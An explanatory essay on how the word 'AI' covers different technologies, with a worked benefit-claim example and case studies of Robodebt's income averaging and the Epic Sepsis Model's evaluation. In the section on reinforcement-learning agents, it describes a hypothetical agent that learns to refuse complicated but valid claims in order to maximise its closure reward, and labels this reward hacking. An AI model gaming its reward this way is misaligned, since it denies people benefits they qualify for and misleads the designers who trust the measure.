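# Does the label "AI" hide different technologies, and does treating language models as one kind of thing lead to misuse?

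## What the word AI covers

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the common name for a wide range of software, including programs that play chess, formulas that score loan applicants, and chatbots that write letters. Researchers have used the name since 1955, and what it covers has changed several times. Some critics believe the name itself leads people to misuse these systems, because they assume that what they learned about one holds for another that works quite differently.

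The best-known argument that the word "AI" covers too much is a thought experiment in *AI Snake Oil* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024). The book imagines a world where bikes, buses, trucks and spacecraft are all called "vehicles" and there are no other words for them. People there argue about whether vehicles harm the environment without noticing that one side means bikes and the other means trucks. When rocket engineers make a breakthrough, the media report that vehicles have become faster, and customers ask their dealers when the faster models will arrive. Fraud thrives because buyers don't know what a vehicle should be able to do. Narayanan and Kapoor, two Princeton computer scientists, argue that this is roughly our situation with the word "AI". Their example is ChatGPT and the software banks use to assess loan applicants. Both are called AI, but they differ in how they work, who uses them,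 what they are used for, and how they fail.

The customers who ring the dealer have heard true news about rockets and drawn a conclusion about cars from it. This mistake is called overgeneralisation, which means applying to one system a conclusion that the evidence supported only for a different one. The story shows how a shared word could produce the mistake, but not how often it does. English speakers have the word "vehicle" too, and hardly any of them confuse a bus with a rocket, because they also know the narrower words and have seen both machines.

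### Where the name came from

The term "artificial intelligence" goes back to a 1955 request for support for a summer workshop. *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues, 1955) proposed that ten people spend two months of 1956 at Dartmouth College in New Hampshire. They would work from the conjecture that people can in principle describe every feature of intelligence so precisely that a machine could simulate it. The proposal listed seven topics: automatic computers, programming a computer to use language, "neuron nets", the theory of how much calculation a problem needs, self-improvement, abstraction, and the role of randomness in creativity.

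The Dartmouth proposal set a goal but left the method open, and its topics already pointed towards different technologies. Under language, it suggested that much of human thought may consist of manipulating words according to rules, which points towards hand-written programs. Under neuron nets, it asked how a set of artificial neurons could form concepts, which points towards today's trained networks.

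John McCarthy, the mathematician who chose the name "artificial intelligence", told Nilsson (2007), in *Oral History of John McCarthy*, "I had to call it something." He half remembered hearing the phrase before but had never been able to trace it. In a book review reproduced in *John McCarthy and the 'AI' schism from 'cybernetics'* (2024), he wrote that he chose a new term partly to escape association with cybernetics, the study of control and feedback, whose focus on analog feedback he thought misguided. The linguist Emily Bender argues in *Artificial Intelligence* (Bender, 2026) that the phrase has been a marketing term since its first use and has never named a coherent set of technologies.

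People have also repeatedly stopped calling techniques AI once they worked well. Early researchers counted programs that could factor polynomials or integrate functions as AI, but when the programs became good, the subject moved to the study of algorithms. O'Toole (2024), in *Quote*, uses this example to introduce many sayings about the habit. In 1971 Donald Michie credited Bertram Raphael with the remark that AI is a collective name for problems that nobody yet knows how to solve properly by computer. In 1979 Douglas Hofstadter credited Larry Tesler with a shorter version, "AI is whatever hasn't been done yet". The most popular version, that as soon as it works no one calls it AI anymore, is usually credited to McCarthy, but the earliest attribution O'Toole found dates from October 2011, after McCarthy's death.

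Narayanan and Kapoor mention spellcheck and robot vacuum cleaners, both of which people called AI when they were new. Appleton's *ai empty pointer* quotes an interview with the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who says that the shortest-path algorithm behind phone directions is classical AI from the late 1960s and early 1970s, but that no one thinks of it as AI now.

Conversely, work on speech, translation and images continued through the so-called AI winters, when funders had lost patience with the field, but often without the AI label. The label came back in the 2020s. Communications of the ACM's *Artificial Intelligence Then and Now* finds it odd that specialists in neural networks returned to it after spending years building up newer names such as "deep learning". The column gives a cultural explanation, which is that "machine learning" sounds technical, whereas everybody has met artificial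 intelligence in films and novels.

Whether a program counts as AI depends partly on its age and on fashion. A buyer who hears that a product "uses AI" learns that it is fairly new, or that the seller wants it to seem new, but very little about how it works. Because methods with a long record of working tend to lose the name, those still called AI are disproportionately ones with an unsettled record.

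### Four families, and one benefit claim

Most of the AI systems discussed below belong to one of four families. These differ in where their behaviour comes from, what they produce, and how they typically fail.

Suppose a housing benefit goes to anyone who earned less than €1,200 in each of the past three months. A claimant earned €1,000 each month, but her employer paid €400 of her February wages in March, so her bank records show €1,000, €600 and €1,400. She qualifies, and a caseworker who had her payslips would immediately see why.

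In **rule-based systems**, people write the decision rules. A programmer at the benefit office might write a rule that approves a claim if the money received is below €1,200 in every month and refuses it otherwise. If the program reads €1,400 for March, it refuses the claim. Its output is a decision, and it can print the exact rule it applied.

Rules alone can produce lifelike results. ELIZA, a chatbot that Joseph Weizenbaum published in 1966, did not learn from data. It held conversations by swapping "I" and "you" and detecting keywords. Bender recounts that if the user's message contained "everybody", the program could ask who in particular the user was thinking of.

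Rule-based systems typically fail on cases that the writer of the rule did not foresee. An older article in Communications of the ACM explains that people can use rules of thumb safely because most of them will ignore a rule when it suggests something stupid, whereas a computer will follow it anyway. These failures are at least consistent. If a rule wrongly refuses a claimant with late wages, it refuses every such claimant, anyone who can read the code can find the line responsible, and one correction fixes all the cases.

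**Predictive models.** A predictive model is a formula fitted to past records that gives a score or a probability for a new case. The office might collect 50,000 old claims, note which ones turned out to be overpaid, and let a fitting procedure find the numbers that best separate the two groups. A very small model of this kind could look like this:

z = −3 + 1.2 × (income varied) + 0.8 × (moved home in the past year)

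probability of overpayment = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Each item in brackets is 1 for yes and 0 for no. People chose which items to include, but the numbers −3, 1.2 and 0.8 came from the old claims. If the claimant's income varied and she moved last year, z is −1 and the probability is about 27%. If neither is true, the probability is about 5%.

So far the formula has only produced a number. If the office sends every claim above 20% to an investigator, her claim goes there because somebody at the office chose that threshold. The 27% isn't plainly wrong, since about 27 of a hundred such claims in the old records may really have been overpaid. But the formula has no input for the late wages, which are the fact that matters. Narayanan and Kapoor give a similar example of three defendants who get the same risk score because they match in age, past offences and family history. One is deeply remorseful,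 the police arrested another by mistake, and the third is eager to offend again.

A subtler failure comes from the records a model is trained on. *Navigating the AI Hype*, Vij's review of the book, retells the case of a model that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as lower risk, so a hospital following it would have sent them home early. More of these patients had in fact survived, but only because hospitals had been giving them more intensive care, which early discharge would have taken away.

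**Language models.** A language model is a neural network, in effect a huge formula with adjustable numbers called weights, trained on large amounts of text. It works in tokens, the words or parts of words into which software cuts a text. Given a run of tokens, the model computes a probability for every token that might come next. After "The claimant must send proof of", the result might be:

| Next token | Probability |
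|---|---|
| income | 0.46 |
| identity | 0.21 |
| address | 0.17 |
| residence | 0.08 |
| all others together | 0.08 |

The surrounding software picks a token, often at random in proportion to these numbers, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. It repeats these steps to produce a whole letter. emptywheel's *What We Talk About When We Talk About AI (Part one)* gives the example of Kant Generator Pro, a simple forerunner that drew only on the philosopher Immanuel Kant's words. After "The" it might well produce "categorical", and after that almost certainly "imperative". A modern model uses far more of the preceding text.

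Training sets the weights in two stages. In the first, pretraining, the developer runs the network over an enormous body of text. The network assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens, and the training procedure adjusts the weights slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. The usual measure of error is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the correct token. In the example, the error is −ln 0.46, or about 0.78, if the next token is "income", and about 1.56 if it is "identity". Repeating this over vast numbers of tokens produces a model that continues text well but is not yet a good assistant, since a plausible continuation of a question may be five more questions.

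In post-training, the developer trains the model further on examples of good answers, then rewards it for answers that human raters prefer or that a program confirms are correct, such as the solution to a sum. The weights normally stay fixed after this, so correcting a chatbot in conversation doesn't change them.

The context, which is the text the model is given for the current answer, changes from one use to the next. It includes the conversation so far and any documents that the user or the software has added. Retrieval means fetching documents from outside the model, such as from the web or an office's files, and adding them to the context. A language model can therefore draw on a fact from its weights, where training has spread it across many numbers and nobody can look it up, or from a document in the context, which a person can open and check.

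A language model given the claimant's whole file and asked for a decision letter may use the payslips to work out that the wages came late, and approve the claim with a clear explanation. Neither the hand-written rule nor the small formula could have done this. The model may also refuse the claim under a "section 14(3)" that does not exist. A false statement presented as fact is called a hallucination, and it can look exactly like the true statements around it. A second run on the same file may produce a different letter, because the choice among tokens involves chance. Putting the actual regulations into the context makes an invented section less likely, though the model can still misread them. Vij reports the book's point that even a model trained only on true statements would produce false ones, because it completes patterns by probability.

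How well a system works is harder to predict from its mechanism. The history column in Communications of the ACM cited word-by-word output as a reason to doubt that language models would produce new ideas, but later models have done so.

**Agents trained by reinforcement learning.** An agent takes a series of actions towards a goal and responds to their results. In reinforcement learning, the agent tries actions and receives numerical rewards, and a training procedure adjusts it to favour the actions that earned more. Games were an early success for the method because a game's score can serve as the reward. DeepMind, a British company, built a system that found winning strategies for a range of old Atari video games.

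An agent could also work through the benefit office's queue, where it can request a document, approve or refuse a claim, or move on to the next file. In this example, it earns one point for each claim it closes and loses five if the claimant gets the case reopened within 30 days. Getting payslips from an employer takes days, while a refusal takes a second and is never penalized because appeals take about two months. During training, the agent therefore learns to refuse anything complicated, including this claimant's case.

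The agent learned that rule from the reward. Nobody wrote it, and no pattern in old claims suggested it. The agent does very well by the office's own measure, but this is reward hacking, which means scoring well on the measure used for reward without doing what the designers wanted.

### Where the families overlap

Real products combine these methods. A chatbot of 2026 is built around a language model whose post-training included reinforcement learning. Many developers take the reward for that learning from a separate predictive model, trained to estimate which of two answers a human rater would prefer. Hand-written software around the language model passes on the developer's instructions, runs searches, and blocks some requests. The term "language-model system" covers the whole product, including its instructions, search, memory, tools and filters.

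The overlap makes it harder to tell which part failed. If a chatbot at the benefit office gives a claimant the wrong income limit, the model may have produced it from its weights, the search may have fetched last year's leaflet, or a programmer may have pasted the wrong figure into the instructions.

Systems in the same technical family can differ in how well they work. AI as Normal Technology's *A sneak peek into the book* compares DALL-E 2, which makes images from written descriptions, with COMPAS, a score meant to predict whether someone will commit another crime. Both learn patterns from data. DALL-E 2 was a striking advance, but COMPAS, with hundreds of data points about each person, did no better than a prediction based on age and number of earlier offences. Much of the difference comes from the task, since the data may not contain enough information to predict what one person will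 do.

DALL-E 2, face recognition and the prediction of protein shapes also fall outside the four families as defined here. Other people divide the field differently. Some researchers sort government systems into five classes, and lawmakers have their own definitions.

### The argument in four steps

The complaint about the name is really a chain of claims, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

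1. The systems that people call AI differ in mechanism.
2. Because of this, they fail in different ways.
3. People infer from the shared name. What they believe about one system, they expect of another.
4. This inference causes misuse.

Whether the technologies called AI share a mechanism is an engineering question. In Princeton Engineering's *'AI Snake Oil'*, an interview with both authors, Kapoor makes the strong claim that these technologies often have nothing to do with each other. That is close to true of a chatbot and a credit score, but less so of products that share parts.

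Systems that work differently can still fail in the same way. In the benefit example, the hand-written rule and the fitted formula both went wrong over the late wages because both used bank records that did not show when she had earned the money. Some lessons, such as the need to find out what data a system uses, may therefore carry over safely from one system to another.

The claim that people draw inferences from the label "AI" is about how people think, so knowledge of software cannot establish it. Communications of the ACM argues, plausibly, that calling language models artificial intelligence leads customers to credit them with abilities they lack, because the computers of science fiction are coldly rational and stick to facts. New users of the early ChatGPT assumed that it looked things up, although it then had neither web search nor a database of facts. But its fluent, confident answers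 to any question could have given the same impression to someone who had never heard the term AI.

The term "language model", or a product name such as ChatGPT, may also cover different systems, such as a model with retrieval and one without, or an old set of weights and a new one. Someone who tried a chatbot in 2022 and correctly concluded that it could not search the web may wrongly assume the same of a later one that can.

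The last claim, about misuse, is causal and the hardest to establish. Boulter (2026), in *Review of AI Snake Oil*, counts "AI" among the "plastic words", vague terms that sound scientific, and says that its imprecision has profound consequences for how people understand, deploy and govern the technologies. Boulter asserts this effect but does not measure it. To show it in a particular case, one has to find the mistaken belief, trace it to another system or to the name "AI", and ask whether people would have acted differently without that belief.

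An example from Narayanan and Kapoor's book shows how difficult it can be to tell whether the label "AI" led to a misuse. A provider in Medicare, the American public health insurance for older people, used a predictive model to estimate how long patients would need care. The model estimated seventeen days for one 85-year-old woman. After seventeen days she was in severe pain and could not push a walker without help, but her insurance payments stopped anyway. Perhaps someone at the provider trusted the estimate because it came from an AI. But Narayanan and Kapoor also suggest that such tools, brought in to hold nursing homes to account, may have become a way to save money. In that case, the staff could have stopped the payments even if they understood the model perfectly.

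## Robodebt, a welfare scheme run on fixed rules

Robodebt is the popular name for a scheme that the Australian government ran from 2015 to 2019 to recover overpaid welfare benefits. A computer program estimated how much people had earned each fortnight, compared this with what they had reported, and raised a debt if the estimate meant they had been overpaid. The estimates were often wrong, and the method was against the law. The program was a very simple rule-based system, though many people now cite Robodebt as a lesson about AI.

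A royal commission led by Catherine Holmes gives the fullest account of Robodebt, and Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints its overview of the scheme. Before Robodebt, the Department of Human Services compared the income that benefit recipients reported with the income that employers reported to the tax office. Each year it picked out about 20,000 files with large mismatches. A compliance officer checked each file, contacted the recipient and, if that didn't settle the matter, required the employer to give details of the payments.

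Robodebt removed most of this work. The department sent the recipient the tax-office figure and told her to explain the difference online. If she didn't reply or couldn't explain it, the program divided the income evenly among the fortnights in the period the employer had given, often the whole year. It did the same if she confirmed that the yearly figure was right, and nobody warned her that it would. This method is called income averaging.

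### How averaging produced debts

Australian law based the benefit on what a person actually earned in each fortnight, so that people would get help when they had little or no income. A simplified example, in Australian dollars, shows the effect of averaging those earnings. A woman earns $2,000 in each of 13 fortnights. In the other 13 she earns nothing and receives a benefit of $550 each fortnight. Suppose that the first $150 of income in a fortnight doesn't affect the benefit, and that each dollar above that reduces it by 50 cents.

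| Per fortnight | 13 fortnights in work | 13 fortnights out of work |
|---|---|---|
| Actual income | $2,000 | $0 |
| Benefit she drew | $0 | $550 |
| Averaged income | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Benefit due on averaged income | $125 | $125 |

She received what she was due. But averaging credits her with an income of $1,000 in every fortnight, which is $850 above the limit and cuts the benefit by $425. The program calculates an overpayment of $425 for each of the 13 fortnights when she had no work, or $5,525 in all. Robodebt could also add a 10 per cent penalty, which would bring her bill to $6,077.50.

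Such errors don't cancel out, even though averaging also lowers her income in the fortnights when she worked. On the averaged figures, she could have drawn $125 in each of those fortnights, or $1,625 in total. Even if the program had given her credit for this, she would still have appeared to owe $3,900, because a benefit can't fall below zero. Once she earns $1,250 in a fortnight, her benefit is gone, and the remaining $750 of her wages can't reduce it further. Averaging moves that $750 into fortnights where it does reduce her benefit.

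In *The Robodebt Tragedy*, Trewin, Fisher and Cressie (2023) attribute the scheme's bias towards debts to Jensen's inequality. When the graph of a formula bends, applying the formula to an average usually gives a different answer from averaging the formula's results. Here the formula gives a benefit of $125 on the average income of $1,000, while her true benefits, $550 and $0, average $275. Over 26 fortnights, the $150 gap adds up to the $3,900.

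Averaging gives the correct benefit for someone who earns $1,000 every fortnight, but it fails for people with uneven work, including many people on benefits. An expert who reported to the commission pointed out in Austaxpolicy that students' incomes were especially likely to be misjudged, because the academic and tax years don't coincide.

### A fault that anyone could have predicted

People decided that the program should spread the income evenly, and no part of the calculation was derived by fitting a formula to past cases. iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body* quotes the commission calling the automation "extremely rigid" because the rules would stay in place until people changed them. The system also had ordinary software faults, and fixing them would not have changed the averaging. It sometimes deleted income that people had declared, or counted the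 same earnings twice when it failed to match two versions of an employer's name.

Income averaging was a fixed rule, so it went wrong in the same way every time, and one casual worker's payslips were enough to expose the flaw. *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (Murray, Cheong and Paterson, 2023) argues that the algorithm's harms were "entirely predictable from the outset" because it was so simple. Systems that learn from data tend to be less predictable, and one case they get wrong may reveal little about how they will handle the next one.

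But a consistent mistake does great damage if nobody stops it. From September 2016 the department sent 20,000 notifications a week, as many cases as it had previously reviewed in a year. In its own trials only about 40 per cent of people had made contact, so it could have expected the program to average the incomes of most of the rest. By late January 2017, averaging had produced debts for 99,404 people, 76 per cent of those the online system had handled.

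Trewin and colleagues report 567,000 averaged debts over the life of the scheme and write that the government conceded about 470,000 were false, which would be an error rate of around 80 per cent. However, the government agreed to refund debts because they rested wholly or partly on averaging, not because it had found that each person owed nothing. Holmes accepted that some recipients owed money, though nobody knows how many.

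### How the scheme ended

Some recipients won appeals at a tribunal because its members held that an average could not prove what someone had earned in a given fortnight. The department corrected those cases but kept the rule. *Conceptualising Contestability* (2021) uses this to show the limits of individual appeals, since many affected people never contested their debts.

Two Federal Court cases forced the government to stop raising debts based on averaged income alone in November 2019. While the cases were under way, the Solicitor-General advised that averaged tax data could not establish a debt without further evidence that the person's income had been steady. The government settled the second case, Amato, and the court declared that averaged income could not satisfy a decision-maker that a debt existed.

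The government later refunded $746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off $1.751 billion in debts. A class action settled in 2020 brought recipients another $112 million. After the royal commission uncovered new evidence, lawyers appealed, and in September 2025 the attorney-general, Michelle Rowland, announced in *Robodebt Class Action Appeal Settlement* that the government would pay a further $475 million. A judge approved the settlement in June 2026. *Robodebt victims share in millions* (SBS News, 2026) reports that about 125,000 people will share the $475 million, and that the scheme has cost the government more than $2.4 billion. Ministers had expected the budget package that included the scheme to save $1.7 billion. SBS News also reports that some of the people affected went without food and some died by suicide.

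### Who called it AI

Trewin, a former head of Australia's statistics agency, and his co-authors call Robodebt an "AI-based scheme". They acknowledge that it used no neural networks, but they count decision trees and other statistical methods as AI. Robodebt divided a yearly income by 26, which isn't a statistical method of that kind. RMIT's *Robodebt Royal Commission final report is handed down* offered journalists the university's "experts in AI bias", but the expert it quoted blamed people's poor judgement about what the machine could do.

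Other papers use Robodebt as a lesson for AI without calling it AI. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) correctly describes it as automated income averaging, then compares the people it harmed with those an unregistered AI agent might harm. The comparison is about whether anyone can trace and challenge a decision, so it doesn't depend on the two systems working alike.

Anton van den Hengel, a professor of machine learning, took the opposite view in the Centre for Augmented Reasoning's *Robodebt Needed More AI, Not Less* (2023). He said there was "no AI used at all" and that people had got the maths wrong. He is right about how the scheme worked. But he also claimed that Robodebt would never have happened if AI had been involved, because AI is very good at maths and has no ideology. This treats AI as one thing with one set of strengths. A predictive model given only yearly incomes would also have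 lacked the fortnightly earnings, and a department determined to find savings could have acted on the model's estimates.

Whether such a program is legally AI depends on the law's definition. The government seems to have promoted it at the time mainly as new technology. *The Robodebt Scandal* (Colquhoun, 2023) quotes a November 2016 press release in which the minister, Alan Tudge, praised a "new online system" for raising $4.5 million in debts a day.

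### Would remedies for learned systems have helped?

Robodebt was not trained on data, so better training data would not have fixed it, though people who mistake it for a learned system may propose that. Better input data would have helped a great deal, and the old process could get it by asking employers when they had paid the money.

The department brought in data scientists after the program had launched. iTnews' *DHS hired Data61 three times to help fix its robo-debt program* dates the contracts with Data61, part of Australia's national science agency, from January 2017. Colquhoun gets the order wrong in writing that the department considered AI first and turned to automation when the data was too poor. Data61 was helping to work out which people should go through the online process. A good model for this might have spared many people a letter, but the program would still have averaged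 the incomes of those it selected.

An audit for bias might have exposed the fault, depending on what it compared. Auditors of a learned system often compare its error rates across groups to find out whether it has picked up a prejudice from its data. If they had compared Robodebt's debts with real payslips, they would have found errors concentrated among people with irregular work. Comparing men with women, or one ethnic group with another, might have shown a difference without revealing its cause. Murray and colleagues do see a bias in the scheme, but they locate it in the political view of welfare recipients as likely cheats, which the program did not learn from data.

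Explaining the debts would also have helped, and would have been much easier than explaining a neural network's output. AUSCL and UNSW Allens Hub's *Submission* (2023) to the commission contains draft wording for a debt letter telling the recipient how the department had averaged her income and that it had assumed she earned the same amount throughout. Anyone with irregular work could have spotted the mistake. The real debt notices did not explain the calculation.

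The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that the government publish the rules behind automated decisions, explain them in plain language and give people a clear way to seek review. It also proposed a body to audit such systems for fairness and bias. These recommendations apply to automated decisions in general, so they cover fixed rules as well as AI. In April 2026 the member of parliament Kate Chaney (2026) was still calling for a framework for all automated decision-making to be in place before the government made more use of AI.

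### Automation and the burden of proof

There is a good case that the label "AI" matters little here. The department harmed people by raising debts on weak evidence and making them prove they did not owe the money, all on an enormous scale. The harm would have been much the same if a neural network had calculated the debts.

The burden of proof was especially heavy because the scheme reached back about five years. The department's own website had told people to keep payslips for only six months, and some of their former employers had gone out of business. Clarke, Michael and Abbas (2023) write that recipients had to "prosecute their innocence". The demand would have been just as unfair if a human official had made it.

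The department also applied the bad rule without automation. In a manual version run in 2015, staff handled the cases but still relied on the tax-office figure to raise a debt when people didn't respond. Automation let the department do this to hundreds of thousands of people, and it removed the officers who might have noticed that a debt made no sense. The commission called this removal of the human element a key factor in the harm.

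### What people believed about the program

Some of the officials who created Robodebt knew about its central legal problem before it began. In late 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for the policy, warned that averaging might be unlawful. In February 2015, officials told ministers that the plan would need new legislation. The proposal that Cabinet approved the next month did not mention averaging and falsely stated that the way income was assessed would not change.

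The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) investigated six people over their part in the scheme. It found, on the balance of probabilities, that one official had intentionally misled colleagues while the Cabinet proposal was being prepared, and that in 2017 another had intentionally misled the Ombudsman, who handles complaints about government. It cleared the other four of corrupt conduct. People who hide a legal problem are not acting on a mistaken idea of how the technology works.

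Other people held false beliefs about Robodebt. In April 2017 the Ombudsman concluded that the program's rules matched the law and produced accurate debts from the available information, and ministers then used his report to answer critics. According to Trewin and colleagues, a minister quoted an error rate of about 1 per cent, but that figure referred to clerical mistakes in data entry. They also suggest that the government took the jump in debts as evidence of widespread fraud. They say it believed that computers don't make mistakes, but they offer no document showing that it acted on this belief. People could have made all of these mistakes without confusing Robodebt with another kind of AI.

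The clearest sign that people deferred too much to the computer comes from the benefit offices. A witness told a Senate committee, whose report barnoldlaw (2022) reproduces, about a woman who kept getting calls from debt collectors. Staff at Centrelink, the benefits agency, told her that the computer was making the calls and that "they can't be overridden". But researchers at ANU who studied the scheme found that staff could override its decisions case by case. The staff may have believed what they told her, or they may have said it to end the conversation.

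## A hospital model that predicted sepsis

The Epic Sepsis Model is a formula that estimates several times an hour how likely a hospital patient is to develop sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted it before anyone independent of its maker had published a test. It is a predictive model, and it failed in ways that hand-written rules like Robodebt's usually don't.

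Sepsis kills more than 350,000 people a year in the United States, according to STAT's *In the battle of sepsis algorithms, performance alone doesn't predict victory*. Antibiotics and fluids work better the earlier they start, but the first signs of sepsis vary from patient to patient and are easy to miss, so a reliable early warning would save lives. Epic was well placed to sell a warning system because more than half of American hospitals and health systems already kept their patient records in its software.

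### From a record to an alert

Epic built the first version of the model from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. *Accuracy of the Epic Sepsis Prediction Model in a Regional Health System* (2019), which had a co-author from Epic, lists the model's inputs as age and other personal details, existing illnesses, vital signs, laboratory results, medication and procedures.

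The method was penalised logistic regression. This gives a formula of the same form as the one that scored benefit claims for overpayment in the earlier example. "Penalised" means that large weights count against a formula during fitting, so an input that adds little ends up with a weight near zero. A tiny version with invented weights could look like this:

z = −4.5 + 0.9 × (fever) + 0.7 × (fast pulse) + 1.3 × (antibiotics ordered)

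score = 100 / (1 + e^(−z))

A patient with none of the three scores about 1. A patient with a fever and a fast pulse scores about 5. If his doctor then suspects an infection and orders antibiotics, his next score is about 17, although nothing in his body has changed.

The score triggers an alert only when it reaches a threshold, which each hospital chooses. Epic suggested a threshold between 5 and 8, and the University of Michigan's hospital, Michigan Medicine, chose 6. In the example, the alert would appear just after the doctor ordered the antibiotics. Epic's real formula had many more inputs, including antibiotics.

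### The 2021 test

In June 2021, Andrew Wong and other researchers at the University of Michigan published the first independent test of the model in JAMA Internal Medicine. They reviewed 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 adults between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 stays, or about 7 per cent.

They first measured how well the scores separated patients who developed sepsis from those who didn't. The usual measure is the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The model's AUC was 0.63. Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* reports AUCs of 0.76 to 0.83 from Epic's own documents and from earlier work with its partners.

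The researchers then looked at the alerts a threshold of 6 would produce. The model's **sensitivity**, the share of patients with sepsis that it flagged, was 33 per cent. Its **specificity**, the share of patients without sepsis that it did not flag, was 83 per cent. It flagged 18 per cent of all stays, and only 12 per cent of those stays involved sepsis.

Most of the sepsis patients the model flagged were already getting treatment, and only 183 had not received antibiotics in time. The model flagged 6,971 hospital stays in all, so staff would have had to respond to alerts on about 38 stays for each patient whose treatment was late.

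### Why only one alert in eight was right

Nearly nine in ten alerts were false, despite a specificity of 83 per cent, because the base rate of sepsis (how common it is among all the patients scored) was low. Out of 1,000 stays, about 70 involve sepsis and 930 don't. The model flags 33 per cent of the 70, which is 23, and wrongly flags 17 per cent of the 930, which is 158.

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
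|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 23 | 158 | 181 |
| No alert | 47 | 772 | 819 |
| Total | 70 | 930 | 1,000 |

Only 23 of the 181 alerts are right, about one in eight. The general formula is:

share of alerts that are right = (sensitivity × base rate) / (sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate))

These figures give 0.0231 / (0.0231 + 0.1581), or about 13 per cent. The study's own result was 12 per cent because it used unrounded numbers.

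Even if the model caught every case of sepsis, more than two-thirds of its alerts would still be false. With a sensitivity of 100 per cent and the same specificity, it would give 70 correct alerts and 158 false ones. When a condition is rare, the group of people without it is very large, so even a small error rate in that group produces many false alarms.

The low rate of sepsis also makes the model look better at ruling out sepsis than it was. About 95 per cent of the hospital stays without an alert were free of sepsis, compared with 93 per cent of all stays.

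### Epic's reply

Epic said that the researchers had left out the tuning a hospital should do before using the model. Its spokesperson told Fierce Healthcare that a threshold of 6 was low and suited a team that "wants to cast a wide net". The spokesperson said doctors and nurses on the wards should use a higher threshold, which would give fewer false alarms.

A higher threshold would have cut the false alarms, but it could not have caught more sepsis cases, and the lower threshold had already missed two thirds of them. It also would not have changed the AUC, which doesn't depend on the threshold.

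Epic had a better argument about how to define sepsis. In its own evaluation, the company identified cases by billing codes, which hospitals assign to get paid, while the Michigan team relied mainly on clinical signs in the record. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers accepted that Epic's analysis was not wrong by its own definition, but called billing codes imprecise and not clinically meaningful. A code shows that a patient had sepsis at some point during the stay, but to test whether a warning came early enough, evaluators need to know when the sepsis began.

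Other hospitals had better results. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, describe a study by Cull and colleagues that found an AUC of 0.83, and 44 per cent lower odds of dying in hospital from sepsis after the alerts began. But Cull and colleagues also used billing codes. Dutta and colleagues warn that staff who are watching for sepsis may record more mild cases, which lowers the death rate even if care doesn't improve. Epic (2021) pointed to another independent study, in which patients received antibiotics faster and did better.

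### Scores that followed the doctors

The Michigan researchers had counted every score up to the moment a patient met the formal criteria for sepsis. By then a doctor had often noticed the problem and begun to act. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) examined how well the model did before doctors began to act.

They used 77,582 stays at the same hospital, 4.9 per cent of which involved sepsis. They inferred that a doctor suspected sepsis from orders for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture (a test for bacteria in the blood) or a lactate test (which can show that organs are short of oxygen). In 85 per cent of the sepsis cases, at least one such order came before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. They then calculated the results three times, leaving out more of the later scores each time.

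| Scores counted | AUC | Sepsis cases flagged | Alerts that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole stay | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Also before the first of these orders | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In the last row, 5 per cent of the flagged patients developed sepsis, about the same as among all patients in the study. Alerts issued before a doctor had acted did not help predict who would develop sepsis.

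The researchers call this problem label leakage, which means that an input contains traces of the answer the model is supposed to predict. In the old records, patients on antibiotics often turned out to have sepsis, so the fitting procedure gave weight to antibiotics. The pattern was real, but it came from doctors' own judgement, so it gave them no new information.

Leakage is probably not the whole explanation, because any model has less data to use early in a stay. Kamran and colleagues also built a simple model that ignored doctors' orders, and its AUC fell from 0.60 to 0.51 when they left out the later scores. Sparse records could therefore account for a good part of the larger drop in Epic's AUC, from 0.62 to 0.47. But when the team compared patients with similar amounts of data, Epic's model still did worse before the first order.

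In *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (2024), Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues also found late warnings when they tested the original version in two county emergency departments in Texas. It caught 14.7 per cent of the sepsis cases, and its median warning time was zero minutes.

*Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that Epic responded to the 2024 study by pointing to hospitals that had used the model in other ways and published good results for patients. That is a fair point about the product as a whole, since an alert can remind busy staff to finish what they started, but it doesn't address the finding that the score could not identify patients whom nobody yet suspected of having sepsis.

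### The revised model

Epic had already replaced the formula by the time Kamran and colleagues published. The second version, released in 2022, consists of many small decision trees. Each tree checks a few facts about the patient and raises or lowers the score slightly. The checks look like hand-written rules, but the fitting procedure chooses them, building each tree to correct errors left by the earlier ones.

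Epic also began recommending that the model be trained on each hospital's own records, according to STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms*. Epic replaced the model's old definition of sepsis with Sepsis-3, an international standard based on signs of infection and organ damage. An Epic spokesperson said Sepsis-3 did not exist when the company developed its first model, according to a news report reproduced in the AI Incident Database.

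The new version performs much better. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed 227,091 encounters at four health systems, with both versions running on the same patients. The new model's AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 and the old one's from 0.65 to 0.84. On scores from before doctors showed any suspicion of sepsis, the new model's AUC was still 0.80 to 0.90.

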